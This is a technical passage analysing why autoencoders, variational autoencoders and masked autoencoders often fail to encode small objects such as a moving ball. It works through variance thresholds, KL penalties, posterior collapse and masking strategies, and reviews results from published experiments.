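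In another experiment, Balestriero and LeCun examined latents by training pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One autoencoder in each pair learned only from the reconstruction loss, while the other also learned to classify the images from its latent. The two could have the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, yet classification accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A good reconstruction is therefore a poor indicator of whether the latent contains small but important variations. The result also means that a large enough latent can include them without making the reconstructions noticeably worse.

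All these tasks are classification. The class of a photograph may depend on many details of a large object, while the ball's state is two numbers that affect only four pixels at a time. So the accuracies of 45% and 55% don't carry over, and neither does the idea that small components are generally the useful ones. In a task that depends on the position of a large robot arm, the largest components might be all an agent needs.

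The measure itself still applies to the ball example, where it equals the R² of a linear probe for a label such as whether the ball is in the left or right half. If training picks arbitrarily among the ball's equal directions, a linear latent with 32 dimensions, one of which encodes brightness, would give an average R² of only about 0.03, and reaching 0.5 would take more than 500 dimensions.

The encouraging result for images without backgrounds doesn't easily extend to small moving objects. In those datasets, which include handwritten digits, the object to recognise covers much of the picture and causes most of its variance. A small ball moving over a static background causes all of the variance, but that variance is still split equally among 1,023 directions. Alignment therefore rises only in proportion to the size of the latent, as on TinyImageNet. Removing the background doesn't make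 the ball's position any easier for a linear autoencoder to encode.

### Broad shading and fine texture

Critics often say that pixel reconstruction favours texture. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) write in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* that it may make a model focus on textures and other local details rather than an image's overall meaning. This seems to contradict the finding that autoencoders learn broad structure first.

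Squared error gives image-wide changes and fine grain the same weight. Suppose every pixel of an image becomes lighter or darker at random in each frame, independently of its neighbours and equally in all three colours, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ignoring this grain adds 30.7 to the squared error, exactly as much as ignoring a brightness drift across the whole image with the same standard deviation. But the drift lies in one direction, while the grain is spread over 4,096 directions with a variance of 0.0075 each, so a single latent dimension can remove all the error from the drift but almost none of the error from the grain.

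In natural images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the variance lies in broad patterns of light and colour. Balestriero and LeCun reconstruct photographs from the components that explain the top 75% of the variance. The low-frequency information in these reconstructions is not enough to identify the objects, which are easier to recognise from the components that explain the other 25%.

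When latent capacity is limited, a model trained with squared error keeps broad shading and blurs fine texture. The flat floors in Burchi and Timofte's reconstructions fit this pattern. Static textures are an exception because they take up no latent capacity.

The complaint about texture makes more sense for models with spare capacity. Once a model has encoded the shading and the large objects, much of the remaining error may come from texture that covers a large area, such as moving leaves or rippling water. Further training and extra dimensions then go mostly towards encoding that texture, which leaves less capacity for a small ball. Broad shading can also be unhelpful for recognising objects, so a model that encodes little fine detail can still miss what an image depicts. Van Assel and colleagues make their remark in an introduction and don't test it separately.

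### When irrelevant variation is strong

More data doesn't necessarily correct the order of importance. *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses artificial data in which one useful direction affects all the values, and each value also has its own noise. If all the values are equally noisy, PCA finds the useful direction once there are enough samples. If some are much noisier than others, PCA can follow the noise instead, and its overlap with the useful direction shrinks to zero as the data grow in dimension, no matter how many samples there are per dimension. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs the whole input learns the same directions as PCA, so it has the same problem. Hiding part of the input can solve it.

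Van Assel and colleagues examined when reconstruction is still the better choice by comparing it with joint embedding, which uses no decoder. Joint embedding trains the encoder to produce similar latents for two altered versions of the same image and distinct latents for different images. The alterations, known as augmentations, can include noise, masking or changes in colour. In their linear analysis, augmentations need less careful selection for reconstruction than for joint embedding when the irrelevant features are weak, but more when those features are strong.

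What counts as strong depends on the features the task needs. In the simplest case, where the augmentations alter only the irrelevant features and data are unlimited, their condition for reconstruction to discard an irrelevant direction in favour of a useful one becomes

r² > λ_irrelevant / λ_useful − 1

where r is the standard deviation of the augmentation divided by that of the irrelevant feature itself. If the useful direction has more variance, the condition holds without any augmentation. This may be the case for a large object in front of a quiet background. For one of the ball's directions against the brightness drift, however, r must be at least 64. The augmentation would have to change the brightness with a standard deviation of 3.2, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

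In this idealised case, joint embedding discards the brightness drift if the augmentations change brightness even slightly. But someone has to know that brightness is irrelevant and choose that augmentation. If the augmentations also shifted the image at random, joint embedding would learn to ignore position, including the ball's.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on ImageNet photographs corrupted with pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur, using a linear classifier on the frozen latents. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, an MAE's accuracy fell by an average of 25.1%, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. BYOL also used a different type of network, so DINO is the better comparison for the MAE. The results agree with the team's analysis but are only indirect evidence about small objects. The corruptions affect the whole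 image and may destroy useful details as well as add irrelevant ones, and the task is again classification.

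## When a variational autoencoder leaves an object out

A VAE may leave a ball out of its latent even if its decoder could draw the ball perfectly and training finds the lowest possible loss. The loss combines squared error with a penalty on information in the latent. Encoding the ball's position can raise the penalty more than it lowers the squared error, depending on how the loss weights the two.

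### What a nat has to buy

For one image, the loss is

L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / (2σ²) + β × KL

averaged over the random latents that the encoder's distribution can produce. The first term comes from treating each colour value as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The larger σ² is, the more the loss treats errors as ordinary noise and the less it gains from correcting them. On a scale from 0 to 1, σ² = 1 means noise with a standard deviation as large as the difference between black and white.

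The KL term limits the information in the latent, and each nat of KL adds β to the loss. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE uses some other value, usually a larger one. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) used a β-VAE to encode a robot's goal images, so β can affect what an agent's goal contains.

Dividing the whole loss by β shows that only the product βσ² affects which solution is best. Encoding a detail lowers the loss if

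reduction in squared error > 2βσ² × nats needed

At σ² = 1 and β = 1, each nat must therefore remove at least two units of squared error. (Some papers attach β to the reconstruction term instead, as *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (2020) does, and a larger β then makes information cheaper.)

### The ball, nat by nat

The ball again occupies one of 1,024 non-overlapping positions. Encoding its exact position takes ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats and removes 7.68 units of squared error, which the loss divides by 2. At σ² = 1 and β = 1, encoding the position would add 6.93 to the loss and remove only 3.84, so the best solution ignores the ball. Adding latent dimensions, training time or network layers would not change this.

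A 3×3 ball has 441 non-overlapping positions. Encoding its position takes 6.09 nats and reduces the reconstruction loss by 8.64 nats, so the best solution includes the ball, whereas it would leave out a 2×2 ball.

The 2×2 ball becomes worth encoding when βσ² falls below 7.68 / (2 × 6.93) ≈ 0.55. The same calculation gives a threshold for other objects:

| Object | Squared error removed | Nats needed | Exact encoding pays if βσ² is below |
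|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 ball | 7.68 | 6.93 | 0.55 |
| 2×2 ball at half the contrast | 1.92 | 6.93 | 0.14 |
| 2×2 ball, present in one frame in ten | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.38 |
| 2×2 peg, always in one of four holes | 5.76 | 1.39 | 2.1 |
| 3×3 ball | 17.3 | 6.09 | 1.4 |
| 4×4 ball | 30.7 | 5.55 | 2.8 |

Rarity matters less here than it did for the error caused by leaving an object out. Encoding a ball that appears in one frame in ten reduces squared error by a tenth as much as encoding one that is always present, but the latent also needs to specify its position in only a tenth of the frames. The only other information needed is whether the ball is present. The peg also takes few bits to encode, because two bits are enough to specify which of its four possible positions it is in.

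For the 2×2 ball at βσ² = 1, every less exact code also does worse than no code. Recording only whether the ball is in the left or right half takes 0.69 nats and reduces the reconstruction loss by less than 0.004. Narrowing the ball down to two positions takes 6.24 nats and reduces the loss by 1.92. A noisy code that gives the right position a probability of one half, and spreads the rest evenly over the others, takes 2.77 nats and reduces the loss by 0.96. Encoding the exact position only when the ball is in one half of the image takes 3.81 nats and reduces the loss by 1.92.

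If the 1,024 positions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on given the latent, the saving is 3.84 × (Σpⱼ² − 1/1,024), and the information is ln 1,024 minus the entropy of those probabilities. At βσ² = 1, the information exceeds the saving unless the probabilities are uniform, in which case both are zero.

A real VAE would need somewhat more than 6.93 nats to encode the ball's position, because its Gaussian codes must fit the Gaussian reference distribution and still be far enough apart to distinguish. With two latent dimensions and evenly spaced codes, the KL term is about 8 nats, which lowers the ball's threshold to about 0.48. The ball would require fewer nats if the rest of the latent already contained some information about its position, as the position of a paddle might. A model that remembers earlier frames can also use fewer nats, because it has to encode only what it couldn't predict.

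### The variance threshold

For a linear VAE on Gaussian data, a similar calculation applies to each principal component separately. Let a direction have variance λ, and let D be the squared error that remains in it after encoding. Reducing the error from λ to D takes ½ ln(λ/D) nats, so the direction contributes

D / (2σ²) + (β/2) × ln(λ/D)

to the loss. This is lowest at D = βσ². But D can't usefully exceed λ, which is the error from encoding nothing, so the best choice is

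D = min(λ, βσ²)

A direction with a variance below βσ² gets no information at all. One with a larger variance gets ½ ln(λ/βσ²) nats.

Tipping and Bishop derived the corresponding solution for probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA that includes pixel noise. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that a linear VAE has the same best solution. They also examined what happens at a fixed σ² when an unused latent dimension starts to encode a new direction very faintly. The gradient strengthens the new code if λ is greater than σ² and removes it if λ is smaller.

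Three directions from the earlier examples show how this works at βσ² = 1:

| Direction | Variance λ | Error left, D | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness drift with standard deviation 0.05 | 30.7 | 1 | 1.71 |
| One direction of an 8×8 block's position | 1.92 | 1 | 0.33 |
| One direction of the 2×2 ball's position | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0 |

This rule is called reverse water-filling in rate-distortion theory, the study of how much information a given accuracy requires. The water level here is βσ². The error in each direction is the smaller of its variance and the water level, so a direction whose variance is below that level keeps all of its variance as error. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) derives the same minimum rule for each Gaussian component of its data. The rule also appears in VAEs because, according to *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute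 Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026), a VAE-style loss follows from rewriting the classical rate-distortion problem with a latent and a decoder.

*Query-based Deep Improvisation* (2019), which applies the method to the latents of a VAE, describes it as giving one bit at a time to the strongest remaining component, with each bit dividing that component's variance by four. In the table above, the first two bits go to the brightness and reduce its variance from 30.7 to 7.68 and then to 1.92. The brightness and the block direction are now equal, and each receives four more bits before both reach 0.0075. The ball's direction ties with them for the next bit only after these ten have been assigned. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) proves that when the budget is very small, only the direction with the largest variance gets any of it.

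A linear VAE therefore encodes any of the ball only when βσ² is below 0.0075, whereas exact nonlinear encoding lowers the loss whenever βσ² is below 0.55. At βσ² = 0.001, a linear code would use about one nat for each of the ball's 1,023 directions, or about 1,030 nats in total, to encode a position that contains only 6.93 nats of information.

Lucas and colleagues showed the effect of the threshold on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They fixed σ² at the best value for a model with 50 latent dimensions, then added more principal components. The model's fit to the data improved until about 200 components, then got worse. The later components still described real variation in the images, but the amount was below the threshold.

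### Which properties enter first

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) studied the order in which a model encodes different properties of an image as its information capacity increases. They used dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. So that the result would not depend on what an encoder can learn, they gave a simplified model the true properties and trained it to set how much noise to add to each one. The decoder then reconstructed the image from the noisy values.

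Instead of fixing a price, they set a target C for the total KL term and penalised any departure from it:

reconstruction loss + γ × |KL − C|

C rose steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below about 5 nats, all the information went to horizontal and vertical position, in equal shares. Size began to enter at about 6 nats, followed by shape and rotation. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructed images showed only a blurry shape in the right place. The size was right at 7.3 nats, the shape at 15.4 and the rotation at 23.8.

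Burgess and colleagues explain this order by how much encoding each property improves the reconstruction. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place produces large errors, while a wrong rotation changes only pixels near the shape's edge. Once the position is fairly precise, the next nat of information improves the reconstruction more if it encodes a different property.

The result supports the idea that a model trained with a pixel loss first encodes the information that reduces the loss most, but it is weak evidence about small objects. Each image contains just one shape, so the experiment doesn't test a small object alongside a larger one. A few nats of information about position already improved the reconstruction, probably because a roughly placed shape overlaps the real one, which a roughly placed 2×2 ball usually doesn't. The nat values also don't carry over to squared error, because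 the decoder used a Bernoulli loss, which treats pixel brightness as a probability.

Researchers still raise C gradually. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes this method, and the loss in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) has a target that also starts at zero. An object that takes 7 nats to encode may be missing early in such a schedule and appear later, but it will never appear if the final target is too low.

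### When the ball is worth encoding but training misses it

A VAE can also ignore an object even when encoding it would lower the loss. This is one form of posterior collapse, in which some or all latent dimensions carry no information about the image. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, distinguish five kinds of collapse. In one, σ² is fixed so high that collapse gives the lowest loss. In another, training settles in a poor local minimum. In a third, which they consider desirable, the VAE switches off dimensions it doesn't need.

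The ball example shows how a local minimum can arise. At βσ² = 0.1, encoding the ball's exact position adds 6.93 nats to the loss and removes 38.4, a large net reduction. But narrowing the ball down to 100 positions adds 2.3 nats and removes only 0.35, and narrowing it down to a block of ten adds 4.6 and removes 3.8. Partial knowledge lowers the loss only when fewer than eight positions remain, so an encoder that improved its estimate gradually would have to increase the loss before it could reduce it.

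Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived a condition for this kind of stability. A VAE that encodes nothing will stay that way under small changes to its networks if βσ² exceeds the largest variance along any principal component. The condition does not require linear networks. For a single ball on a static background, the largest variance is 0.0075, which leaves a wide range in which training can fail although the price is right:

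| βσ² | Solution with the lowest loss | If the VAE currently ignores the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.55 | Ignores the ball | Small changes don't help |
| Between 0.0075 and 0.55 | Encodes the ball | Small changes still don't help |
| Below 0.0075 | Encodes the ball | Small changes lower the loss |

Li and colleagues present their condition as the point where collapse begins, and their experiments support this. On artificial Gaussian data whose largest variance was 1, a nonlinear VAE's KL term reached zero at σ² = 1. On CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to 8×8 greyscale images and rescaled, the predicted and observed thresholds were both about 23.8. A convolutional β-VAE trained on images of clothing collapsed at a β of about 22, as predicted.

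These tests used very small images with broad variation, where a little information already reduces the error. The condition guarantees that a collapsed VAE is stable, but a better solution may still exist. For Gaussian data and a linear decoder, collapse becomes stable at the same threshold where it becomes the best solution, but for the ball the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 70. Training might still reach the better solution, since large steps and random noise can carry a network past a small barrier in the loss, and a convolutional encoder may find the ball's exact position without first learning a rough one.

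Dai and colleagues give a more general reason to expect bad local minima. They proved that even a tiny nonlinearity in the decoder can create one when another solution reconstructs the training data perfectly. They then trained autoencoders of increasing depth without a KL term. Beyond a certain depth, the error on the training images rose, although the deeper networks could represent everything the shallower ones could. Convolutional networks and networks with skip connections showed the same trend. VAEs with the same architectures reconstructed the images even less well, and the deeper VAEs had more latent dimensions that carried almost no information.

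The experiments show that a strong penalty on latent information isn't the only possible cause. However, they measured error over whole images, so we can't tell from them which objects were left out.

One way to tell the two causes apart is to train with a low βσ² until the latent contains the ball, then raise βσ² to its normal value. If the ball stays, the original training missed an available solution. If it disappears, the KL penalty is the more likely cause. Lucas and colleagues found that VAEs trained with a gradually increasing KL weight typically collapsed again once the weight reached its normal value. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, at least in their models, although they counted collapsed dimensions and did not look for particular objects.

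Counting collapsed dimensions is a poor way to test whether a VAE has encoded the ball, because the VAE can use every latent dimension to encode only lighting and background.

### Isn't σ² arbitrary?

The ball is excluded at σ² = 1 and included at σ² = 0.5, and nothing about the scene favours either value. One could fairly object that the exclusion therefore results from careless settings and not from pixel reconstruction itself. Small differences in how programmers write the loss can decide the outcome. For example, using squared error without the factor of ½, alongside an ordinary KL term, is equivalent to setting σ² = 0.5. Encoding the ball then lowers the reconstruction term by 7.68 and raises the KL term by 6.93, or by about 8 with Gaussian codes, so the ball is close to the threshold for inclusion.

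Averaging the squared error has a much larger effect. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, warn that common implementations average both parts of the loss over their dimensions instead of summing them. For a 64×64 colour image and a latent with 32 dimensions, averaging both parts is equivalent to setting βσ² to 192. The latent would then leave out even the brightness drift, which has a variance of 30.7. Averaging only the squared error raises the equivalent value to 6,144. Practitioners usually compensate by tuning β, so these figures describe the untuned loss.

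A more principled answer is to learn σ² together with the networks. The loss then needs a term that was constant before:

L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / (2σ²) + N ln σ + KL

where N is the number of colour values. The new term prevents the model from reducing the loss by simply assuming more noise. For given reconstructions, the best σ² is the mean squared error per value, which Rybkin and colleagues calculate directly from each batch of images.

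Learning σ² stops the KL penalty from keeping the ball out of the latent representation. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a decoder that draws only the average image has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the learned σ² stays below the ball's threshold of 0.55. Suppose a video background with a standard deviation of 0.2 remains completely unexplained. The learned σ² is then about 0.04, and encoding the ball lowers the reconstruction loss by about 96 while adding a KL penalty of 6.93. Even a ball with a contrast of just over 0.2 would be worth encoding.

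On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, Rybkin and colleagues' model learned a σ² equivalent to a β of about 0.006. They judged the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The learned setting gave an FID of 22.3, compared with 27.9 for the best β they had tried by hand and 70.4 for β = 1. Lowering β also made the latent carry more information about the image. None of these measurements concerned small objects, but they show that the usual β of 1 can be far too high.

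A lower σ² makes every kind of information more worth encoding, but learning σ² doesn't make the ball more important relative to the background. A latent with too few dimensions for all the information may still omit the ball.

The rest of the image also affects whether the VAE encodes the ball, through its effect on σ². In the example with the unexplained video, σ² is 0.04, well above the 0.0075 below which small steps towards encoding the ball start to lower the loss. Encoding the ball fully would lower the loss, but a VAE that ignores it can remain stuck. To bring σ² below 0.0075, the model would first have to explain more than four-fifths of the video's variance. On a static background, the mean squared error from ignoring the ball is only about 0.0006, so learning σ² removes this obstacle as well.

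Dai and colleagues describe the same difficulty for whole images. If a deep network reconstructs badly, its best σ² is high, which favours collapse. They think starting with a low KL weight may not help, because poor reconstructions still imply a high σ².

Lucas and colleagues found that the starting value of σ² matters even when the model learns σ². They trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST and counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. With σ² fixed at 10, 90% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at σ² = 1 and none at 0.01. When the model learned σ², it ended between about 1.2 and 1.3 whatever the starting value, yet 74% of the dimensions collapsed when it started at 10 and only 23% when it started at 0.01. They had transformed the pixel values, so these σ² values aren't comparable with those for the ball. In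 a linear VAE, learning σ² turns collapsed solutions into saddle points that training can escape, but in these nonlinear networks training evidently didn't always escape them.

Rybkin and colleagues got much worse images when they used a separate σ² for each pixel instead of one shared value. On SVHN the FID rose from 22.3 to 114.7, and training was unstable unless they limited the range of the variances. They suspect that the model fits the pixels it can predict most accurately at the expense of the others. Separate variances might help with small objects, since errors in parts of the image that change little would count for more than errors in a flickering background. But a moving ball makes the pixels along its path hard to predict, so separate variances could just as easily reduce the ball's weight in the loss as increase it.

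## What masked autoencoders do with small objects

The usual loss does little to make a masked autoencoder encode a ball that fits inside one patch. If the patch is hidden, the encoder never receives the ball's pixels, and if the patch is visible, the loss excludes them. The latent may still encode the ball, because it has far more capacity than the latents of the earlier models.

### From patches to pixels

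He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced the method for photographs of 224×224 pixels. One training step works like this:

1. Cut the image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels.
2. Remove 75% of them at random, which leaves 49.
3. Turn each remaining patch into a vector, add a code for its position, and pass the vectors through the encoder, which lets information flow between patches.
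4. Insert a placeholder vector, with its own position code, for each missing patch.
5. Pass the full set through a much smaller decoder, which predicts the pixels.
6. Compute the mean squared error on the 147 hidden patches only, and adjust both networks.

After training, the encoder receives whole images.

Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a model could fill a few gaps by extending nearby lines and textures. Hiding most of the image makes the task harder. As He and colleagues raised the hidden share to 75%, a linear classifier's accuracy on the latents rose from 54.6% to 73.5%.

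*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) leaves visible patches out of the loss because including them lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. *A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (2026) does the same to keep the model from wasting capacity on copying visible pixels. But if nothing else in the image predicts a small object, such as a ball, copying its visible pixels is almost the only task that would reward the model for encoding it.

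### How often the ball disappears

A 2×2 ball can occupy 223 × 223 = 49,729 positions in a 224×224 image. In 88.7% of them it lies inside a single patch, in 11.0% it touches two patches, and in 0.3% it touches four. With 147 of the 196 patches hidden, the chances are:

| Patches the object touches | All hidden | Some hidden | None hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
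| 4 | 31% | 68% | 0.4% |

Averaged over all positions, the whole ball is hidden in 73% of training images. In those images, the visible patches show only that the ball is somewhere in the hidden region. Each hidden pixel has about a 0.01% chance of being covered by the ball, so the best prediction is plain background. At the contrast used earlier, predicting background adds 7.68 to the summed squared error, and no change to the encoder can reduce that amount.

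In another 23% of images the whole ball is visible, and the loss skips it. Only the remaining 4% give the encoder a real reason to record the ball, because the visible part shows where the hidden part must be. Encoding the ball therefore lowers the summed error by about 0.17 per image on average, or 2% of what it could save in an ordinary autoencoder. (A visible ball also tells the decoder that the hidden patches contain no ball, but this saves almost nothing.)

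The brightness drift is different because any visible patch reveals it and the decoder can apply it to all the hidden ones. An MAE's loss rewards encoding whatever helps to predict other patches. An object that spans four patches is often worth encoding, because its visible parts help to predict the rest. A visible ball would also be worth encoding if it helped to predict a hidden paddle.

The latent may keep some trace of a visible ball even if training gives little or no reward for keeping it. He and colleagues' default encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each patch, which has only 768 colour values, so it doesn't have to discard the ball. An agent that uses a single summary vector for the whole image is more likely to lose the ball.

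MAE latents can be useful for finding objects. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects, He and colleagues' larger detector reached an average precision of 53.3 after MAE pre-training and 49.3 after supervised pre-training. However, these scores combine objects of all sizes, and the encoder was trained further on the labelled data.

### Giving every patch the same weight

He and colleagues also tried a different target for the decoder. They subtracted each patch's mean μ from its values and divided by its standard deviation s:

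yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / s

The squared values of y add up to 768 for every patch with any variation, so a faint pattern counts as much as a strong one. In an otherwise flat patch, the ball's pixels become 7.9 and the background becomes −0.13, whatever the ball's original contrast. Without normalisation, a patch of video background with a standard deviation of 0.2 would contribute about four times as much error as the ball's patch, whereas with normalisation they contribute equally.

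Subtracting each patch's mean also removes the brightness drift from the target, because the drift adds the same amount to every value in a patch. In the earlier examples, the drift was the main thing competing with the ball for capacity in the latent representation.

Normalisation divides by each patch's standard deviation, which is zero for a perfectly flat patch. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and the patch then has a target of all zeros. A nearly flat patch causes more trouble if its only variation is camera noise of about one brightness step, because normalisation amplifies that noise until it counts as much as the ball. This matters less in a simulator with clean surfaces than in camera images, where the loss may contain a lot of unpredictable noise.

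Normalisation raised He and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 84.9% to 85.4% after fine-tuning and from 73.5% to 73.9% with a linear classifier. Reconstructing only the 96 largest principal components of each patch lowered both figures. They conclude that fine detail in the target is useful. But normalisation adds no information about where a hidden ball is, so it can help only when something visible indicates the ball's position.

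### What masking does in the linear theory

Balestriero and LeCun, whose filtering experiments suggested that recognition often depends on small components, also asked whether corrupting the input could make an autoencoder learn more useful features. In their linear model, the encoder receives a corrupted image and the decoder reconstructs the whole original. Their theorem gives the best encoder for any type of corruption. The solution depends on the corruption only through the average corrupted image and the average products of pairs of corrupted values.

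For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the theorem amounts to ranking each principal component, with variance λ, by

λ² / (λ + σ²)

This score always increases with λ, so the noise does not change the order and the encoder keeps the same K components. Balestriero and LeCun prove that such noise therefore does not affect a linear classifier trained on the latents, whatever the labels.

Masking can change the order because it affects patterns within one patch differently from patterns that extend across many. For the directions in the ball example, hiding each patch with probability m gives a score of

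λ / (1 + ρm / (1 − m))

where ρ is the fraction of the direction's variance that would remain if different patches varied independently. For the brightness drift over 196 patches, ρ is 1/196, and for nearly all of the ball's directions it is 1. At m = 0.75, the drift keeps 98% of its original score and the ball only 25%. Masking therefore pushes the ball further down the order.

The remaining 25% comes from images in which the ball is visible, because the theorem's loss covers the whole image. An MAE's loss excludes those visible pixels, so it removes most of this remaining reward too.

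The theorem shows that masking can help with some tasks, and Balestriero and LeCun measured when it does. They varied the masking probability from 0 to 99% and used masks of 1×1, 2×2 and 4×4 pixels. On CIFAR-100, where reconstruction and classification initially needed quite different features, masking made those features more similar. On a dataset of Arabic digits, where the features already matched well, every mask larger than a single pixel made the match worse. The benefits shrank as the latent grew, and the best mask size differed between datasets.

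The mask's shape also affected accuracy in He and colleagues' deep networks. With 75% of the image hidden, linear accuracy was 73.5% for random patches, 66.0% for a regular grid and 63.9% for large blocks. Hiding only half the image in blocks gave 72.3%. All these results are for image classification, so they are no reason to expect the same benefit for the position of an independent ball.

### Masked World Models

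In *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022) encountered the hidden-object problem when they trained MAEs on images from Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. In one task the arm pulls a coffee cup, and in another it inserts a peg into the side of a block. The reconstructions did not show the exact position of the cup or block within hidden patches.

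Even a perfect model couldn't place a fully hidden cup if nothing visible revealed its position. A model that fails to reconstruct the cup may therefore still represent it in the latent when the encoder receives the whole image.

Seo and colleagues' solution was to pass the image through three convolutional layers before masking. These layers turn a 64×64 image into an 8×8 grid of features, and the model masks 75% of these features instead of masking raw patches. Each feature draws on a 22×22-pixel window, and the windows overlap heavily, so information about a small object reaches several features. Away from the edges, the features that cover a 2×2-pixel ball are all hidden at once only about 9% of the time, compared with 71% for ordinary 8×8 patches.

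Two other changes favour small objects. The loss covers every pixel, so recording an object lowers the loss even when the object is not masked. The autoencoder also predicts the reward, which often depends on the object's position. A separate world model, based on DreamerV2 (2021), then learns to predict the frozen latents.

The resulting agent succeeded in 81.7% of attempts across the 50 Meta-World tasks, compared with 67.9% for DreamerV2. Its success rate exceeded 80% on Pick Place, a small-object task that DreamerV2 struggled to solve. On two of the harder tasks, DreamerV2 was still behind after six million environment steps, so slow learning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

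The gap was even larger on Reach Target, a task from another robot benchmark, RLBench, in which the arm has to reach a red block that moves between attempts. Seo and colleagues' agent succeeded more than 80% of the time and DreamerV2 less than 20%. The new world model's predictions included the red block in the right place, while DreamerV2's did not. The new autoencoder also reconstructed the blue and orange blocks, which don't matter for the task, but the world model's predictions left them out. This suggests that an object the autoencoder can reconstruct may still be lost when a second model predicts the latents.

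In ablations on three Meta-World tasks, masking convolutional features worked much better than masking patches when both versions included reward prediction. Removing reward prediction also hurt performance considerably. Masking 75% of the features worked better than masking 25%, 50% or 90%, and using all the latent vectors worked better than using only the summary vector.

This is good evidence that the way an autoencoder hides its input matters for control. The reason feature masking helped is less clear, because Seo and colleagues describe the full-image loss as a departure from MAE, and the patch-masking comparison may not have used it. Testing ordinary patch masking with a loss on every pixel would help settle this. Seo and colleagues also tested a VAE's latents, which failed on most of the tasks tried, so training the encoder separately from the world model was not enough by itself.

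### Using smaller patches

Microscope images pose a similar problem because one image can contain many small cells. Wagner, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller (2023), in *Self-supervised pseudo-colorizing of masked cells*, argue that MAE masks suit images with one main subject but can cover whole cells, leaving the model no visible part to work from. They instead use smaller patches with unmasked borders and hide only a third of the image. Their full method beat MAE-style pre-training, but it also trained the model to add artificial colours, so the masks may not account for all of the improvement.

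In *Masked strategies for images with small objects*, Gillis, Hill and colleagues (2025) varied the masks more systematically. They trained MAEs on 64×64 images of blood, each with 16 channels instead of the usual three, using patches 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide and hiding 50%, 75% or 90% of them. They then used each encoder as the starting point for a network that labels every pixel. Platelets were the hardest component to label, since some cover only one pixel.

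With half the patches hidden and a medium-sized labelling network, the results were:

| Patch width | Chance that a 2×2 object is fully hidden | Reconstruction error | Platelet F1 after pre-training | Platelet F1 from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 0.328 | 0.935 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.375 | 0.898 | 0.890 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.478 | 0.881 | 0.894 |

(The chances follow from the same calculation as before; the other figures are Gillis and colleagues' results.)

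In the last column, the control without pre-training, patch width made little difference, so the advantage of small patches probably came from what the MAE learned. Gillis and colleagues report a statistically significant gain for platelets with 2-pixel patches in the three smallest labelling networks. In the smallest, the F1 score rose from 0.736 to 0.867. Across all types of object, however, they found no significant benefit from pre-training.

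Hiding more patches increased the reconstruction error, which reached 0.720 with 8-pixel patches and 90% hidden. Some reconstructions lost cells or mixed up red and white ones. But the share of hidden patches had only a modest effect on platelets, and patch size seems to have mattered more. With 2-pixel patches, platelet F1 was 0.931 with 75% hidden and 0.919 with 90% hidden.

The errors are not strictly comparable across patch sizes, because Gillis and colleagues normalised the pixels using each patch's own mean and standard deviation, which change with patch size. The F1 scores don't measure the frozen latent, since the encoder was trained on the labels during the second half of the run. Smaller patches can't make every small object easier to predict. A one-pixel platelet always lies in a single patch, so its chance of being hidden depends only on the share of patches removed. Smaller patches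 are more likely to help with clumps of platelets.

Smaller patches also require more computation. Halving the patch width quadruples the number of patches, so comparing every patch with every other one takes sixteen times as much computation. Seo and colleagues chose convolutional features partly to avoid this.

### Choosing patches by difficulty or motion

Another approach keeps the patches but chooses more carefully which ones to hide. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrap Masked Visual Modeling via Hard Patches Mining*, train an additional network to predict which patches will have the highest reconstruction error. The masks are random at first, then the share of hidden patches chosen for their difficulty rises steadily to half, while the rest remain random.

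After 200 passes through ImageNet, the method reached 82.95% accuracy, compared with 82.23% for an ordinary MAE. Predicting the errors without changing the masks gave 82.49%. On COCO, the full method raised average precision in object detection by 1.58 points. But always hiding the hardest patches lowered ImageNet accuracy to 81.40%, because the visible patches then contained little except background.

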